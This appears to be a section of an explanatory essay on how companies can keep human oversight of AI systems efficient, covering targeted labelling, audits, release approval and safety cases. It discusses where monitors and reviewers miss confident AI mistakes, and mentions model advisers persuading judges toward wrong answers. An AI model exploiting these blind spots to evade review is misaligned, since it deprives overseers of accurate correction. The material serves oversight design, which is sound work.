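The simple rule assumes that the person is equally likely to misjudge good and bad cases. In the third row of the first table, the system is right 90% of the time and a bad outcome loses 5g. If a reviewer is wrong on 10% of the good cases and 10% of the bad ones, asking her adds 0.36g per case. If she is instead wrong on exactly the 10% of cases that the system gets wrong, asking her adds nothing, because she approves everything.

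A reviewer's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether she is worth asking. The company needs to know how accurate she is on the cases the system gets wrong. A rater who learned about the seasons from the chatbot could do well on a general astronomy test and still be useless for correcting that chatbot.

### Sending people only the hard cases

A company that can't ask people about everything has to choose what to show them. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested one way to choose. GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. A program reverses the labels at the bottom of the ranking, and people judge the pairs just above them. The next reward model trains on the human labels, which usually count four times, and on pairs where the earlier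 reward model agreed strongly with the label. The researchers then repeat the process.

On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the comparisons (roughly 9,700) raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. On HH-RLHF, each targeted label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair, and on the summaries about five times as much. In one test on HH-RLHF, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% when the researchers added them.

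But Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels for this experiment from existing datasets rather than collecting new ones. They trained a reward model on those labels, reversed the ones it disagreed with, and treated the result as the truth. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the other dataset. The changes may have fixed more labels than they broke, since a language model trained on the changed labels did better according to an AI judge. But labels that one reward model has changed are probably easier for another to learn, so a company with real annotators might need more than 6%.

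The method also looks for labels that don't fit the general pattern. If GPT-4o always labels the wrong explanation of the seasons as better, the reward model will learn to score it higher too, and those pairs will end up among the most trusted. People check a sample of the trusted pairs at the start, but that sample is less than 0.1% of the data.

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters from Prolific checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable judgements that agreed with the majority. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

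The researchers then compared people with the AI on the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. People were right on 71.3% of them and the AI on 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, so a company would need people for only 15% of the sentences.

By the same figures, this approach would miss more than half of the AI's mistakes. The AI made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences. It was confident about the other 125 or so, and a company using this approach would never show them to a person. Sending people the uncertain cases is an efficient use of their time, but it can't be the only check.

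### What to show the reviewer

Developers can also try to improve each human judgement. In *critique*, a model points out possible faults in an answer. In *debate*, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person picks the winner, on the theory that the truth is easier to defend.

Earlier results were mixed. Jain and colleagues report that OpenAI's CriticGPT did better than individual people at finding faults, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Debate helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. A single persuasive adviser can do harm. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which model advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, and so became less accurate.

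Recchia and colleagues had people read a model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a very simple debate, but this brought no clear overall improvement. Jain and colleagues got better results without the arguments. They compared ten kinds of help on the sentences where the AI was unsure. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence. When they saw only its search results and quotations from sources, they benefited if the AI was right and did no worse if it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

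This fits the example with the operating systems, since seeing the evidence helps the person decide, while seeing a verdict makes her more likely to defer. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. A company that tested its tools only once, on new raters, could keep using them long after they had stopped working.

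A reviewer who notices an error may still not correct it. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts marked 44% of the planted errors as wrong, along with 10% of the correct ratings. But when they could revise their own ratings, they did so in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% for correct AI ratings. A company that counts only changed ratings would lose much of what its experts noticed, so it should also record their doubts.

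Asking experts to check everything is a poor alternative. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to check borderline grades or the kinds of mistake they expected the AI to make.

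### Checks before release and before training

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they review many outputs and decide whether to retrain or redesign the system. Systemic oversight needs far fewer decisions, but each one matters more.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service model that learns from its own failed conversations at a food-delivery business run by the Chinese company Meituan. A more advanced outside model inspects its work around the clock and classifies each failure as caused by the customer-service model or by something else, such as a faulty tool. If the customer-service model caused the failure, the system finds its first wrong decision, works out a better one, and uses that in training.

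Each new version must score at least as well as the current one in simulations and inspections. It must then pass a comparison on real customers, and a person must approve its release. Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The share for GPT-5.4, the model the system was meant to replace, was 4.60%. Customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it.

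The failure rate is weaker evidence than the satisfaction figures, because the outside model drives the inspections and also helps produce the training corrections. If it doesn't detect some kind of mistake, training won't correct that mistake and the inspections won't count it. Jiang and colleagues compared training methods but not release rules, so the results don't show how much the human approval contributed. With a common alternative training method, the model learned to hand customers over to a person immediately and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, but an automatic test is enough to block a model like that.

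A person is more useful when the scores look good. Suppose each new version is 0.2 points worse than the last but passes by luck. After ten releases the model is two points worse, though it has never failed the test. The comparison with GPT-5.4 would reveal this, but only while GPT-5.4 is in use, so somebody has to decide to keep an old version. The person who approves releases also needs the power to refuse, which OpenAI's testers didn't have in April 2025.

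Approval before release comes too late if a model can do damage during training, for example because it has internet access. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training runs. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in its particular setting. The developer has to show why serious faults are unlikely, rather than wait for a reviewer to find one.

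For a training run, the argument might include the claims that the reward code never receives the model's reasoning and that better outputs get higher scores. Simple tests could provide the evidence. Such tests might have caught the errors that exposed a model's reasoning to the reward code at Anthropic and reversed the sign of the reward at OpenAI.

Writing a safety case takes little work compared with labelling, since a company writes one per run and can reuse much of it. But a safety case covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and they may overlook the same ones as the people who designed the training. It could also become paperwork that makes a risky run look respectable, as Green feared about human oversight of government algorithms. An outside reviewer with access to the evidence would reduce both problems but not remove them.

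### How many cases to audit

A random audit is the simplest way to find confident mistakes. If a fault affects 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of containing at least one affected case.

Finding the fault also requires a reviewer who recognises it. If reviewers recognise it half the time, they will find it in only 0.5% of cases, and a sample of 300 will have only a 78% chance of revealing it. The company needs a sample of about 600 to raise that chance back to 95%. As a rule of thumb, the sample size needed for a 95% chance is 3 divided by the product of the fault's frequency and the reviewers' chance of recognising it.

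The audit would need about 680 reviews if its reviewers performed like the experts in *EduPanel*, who caught 44% of planted errors. They would flag about three real faults and 67 correct cases, and the company would need time to investigate all 70 or so reports. Even if the audit found nothing, that would be weak evidence that no fault exists. Rarer faults require many more reviews. A fault in one case in 10,000 would take about 60,000 reviews at a recognition rate of 50%. A program is a better way to look for such a rare fault, once somebody knows what to look for.

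The company can estimate the recognition rate by planting known errors among the cases. If it plants 50 and reviewers catch 22, the estimate is 44%, give or take about 14 percentage points. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so this is probably an upper estimate. If every reviewer shares the misconception behind a fault, the recognition rate for that fault is zero, and reviewing more cases won't reveal it.

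A small audit is enough to find common errors. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI was wrong on nearly 8% of the sentences it was confident about. A random sample of 300 of those sentences would have contained about 23 errors, enough to reveal patterns that the company could correct everywhere.

### Which human inputs to drop first

The remaining human work can be small if a company divides it between checks that miss different things.

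| Human input | Approximate amount of work | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on uncertain cases | 6% to 15% of cases in the two experiments | Mistakes where the system is unsure | Confident mistakes |
| Random audit | 300 to 700 cases for a fault affecting 1% | Common mistakes, including confident ones | Rare faults and shared misconceptions |
| Approval before release | One decision per version | Changes in overall behaviour | Faults that reviewers don't notice |
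| Safety case | One argument per training run | Setup errors that somebody foresaw | Unforeseen dangers |

A company loses least by dropping routine human labels on easy cases. Where a good AI rater is confident and a random audit finds few errors, paying people to repeat its judgement adds little and can add mistakes. The same is true of marking answers against a reliable key, although someone should still examine cases where a strong model disagrees with the key. If dropping these labels turns out to be a mistake, the company can quickly buy more. Jain and colleagues, for example, recruited 475 raters for one experiment.

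Knowledge of what people want from the system is hard to replace because a model can't always infer it, as in the poetry experiment. The random audit is also worth protecting because cutting it from the budget would leave undetected errors in the data without lowering any of the scores the company watches.

Specialists who can judge difficult cases without the model's help are the hardest people to replace. A company can't hire them as quickly as raters, and they may lose some of their skill if they only approve AI output. The company can keep them in practice by having them solve some cases before they see the model's answer. This costs more per case than a quick approval, but it also gives the company independent answers to compare with the model's.
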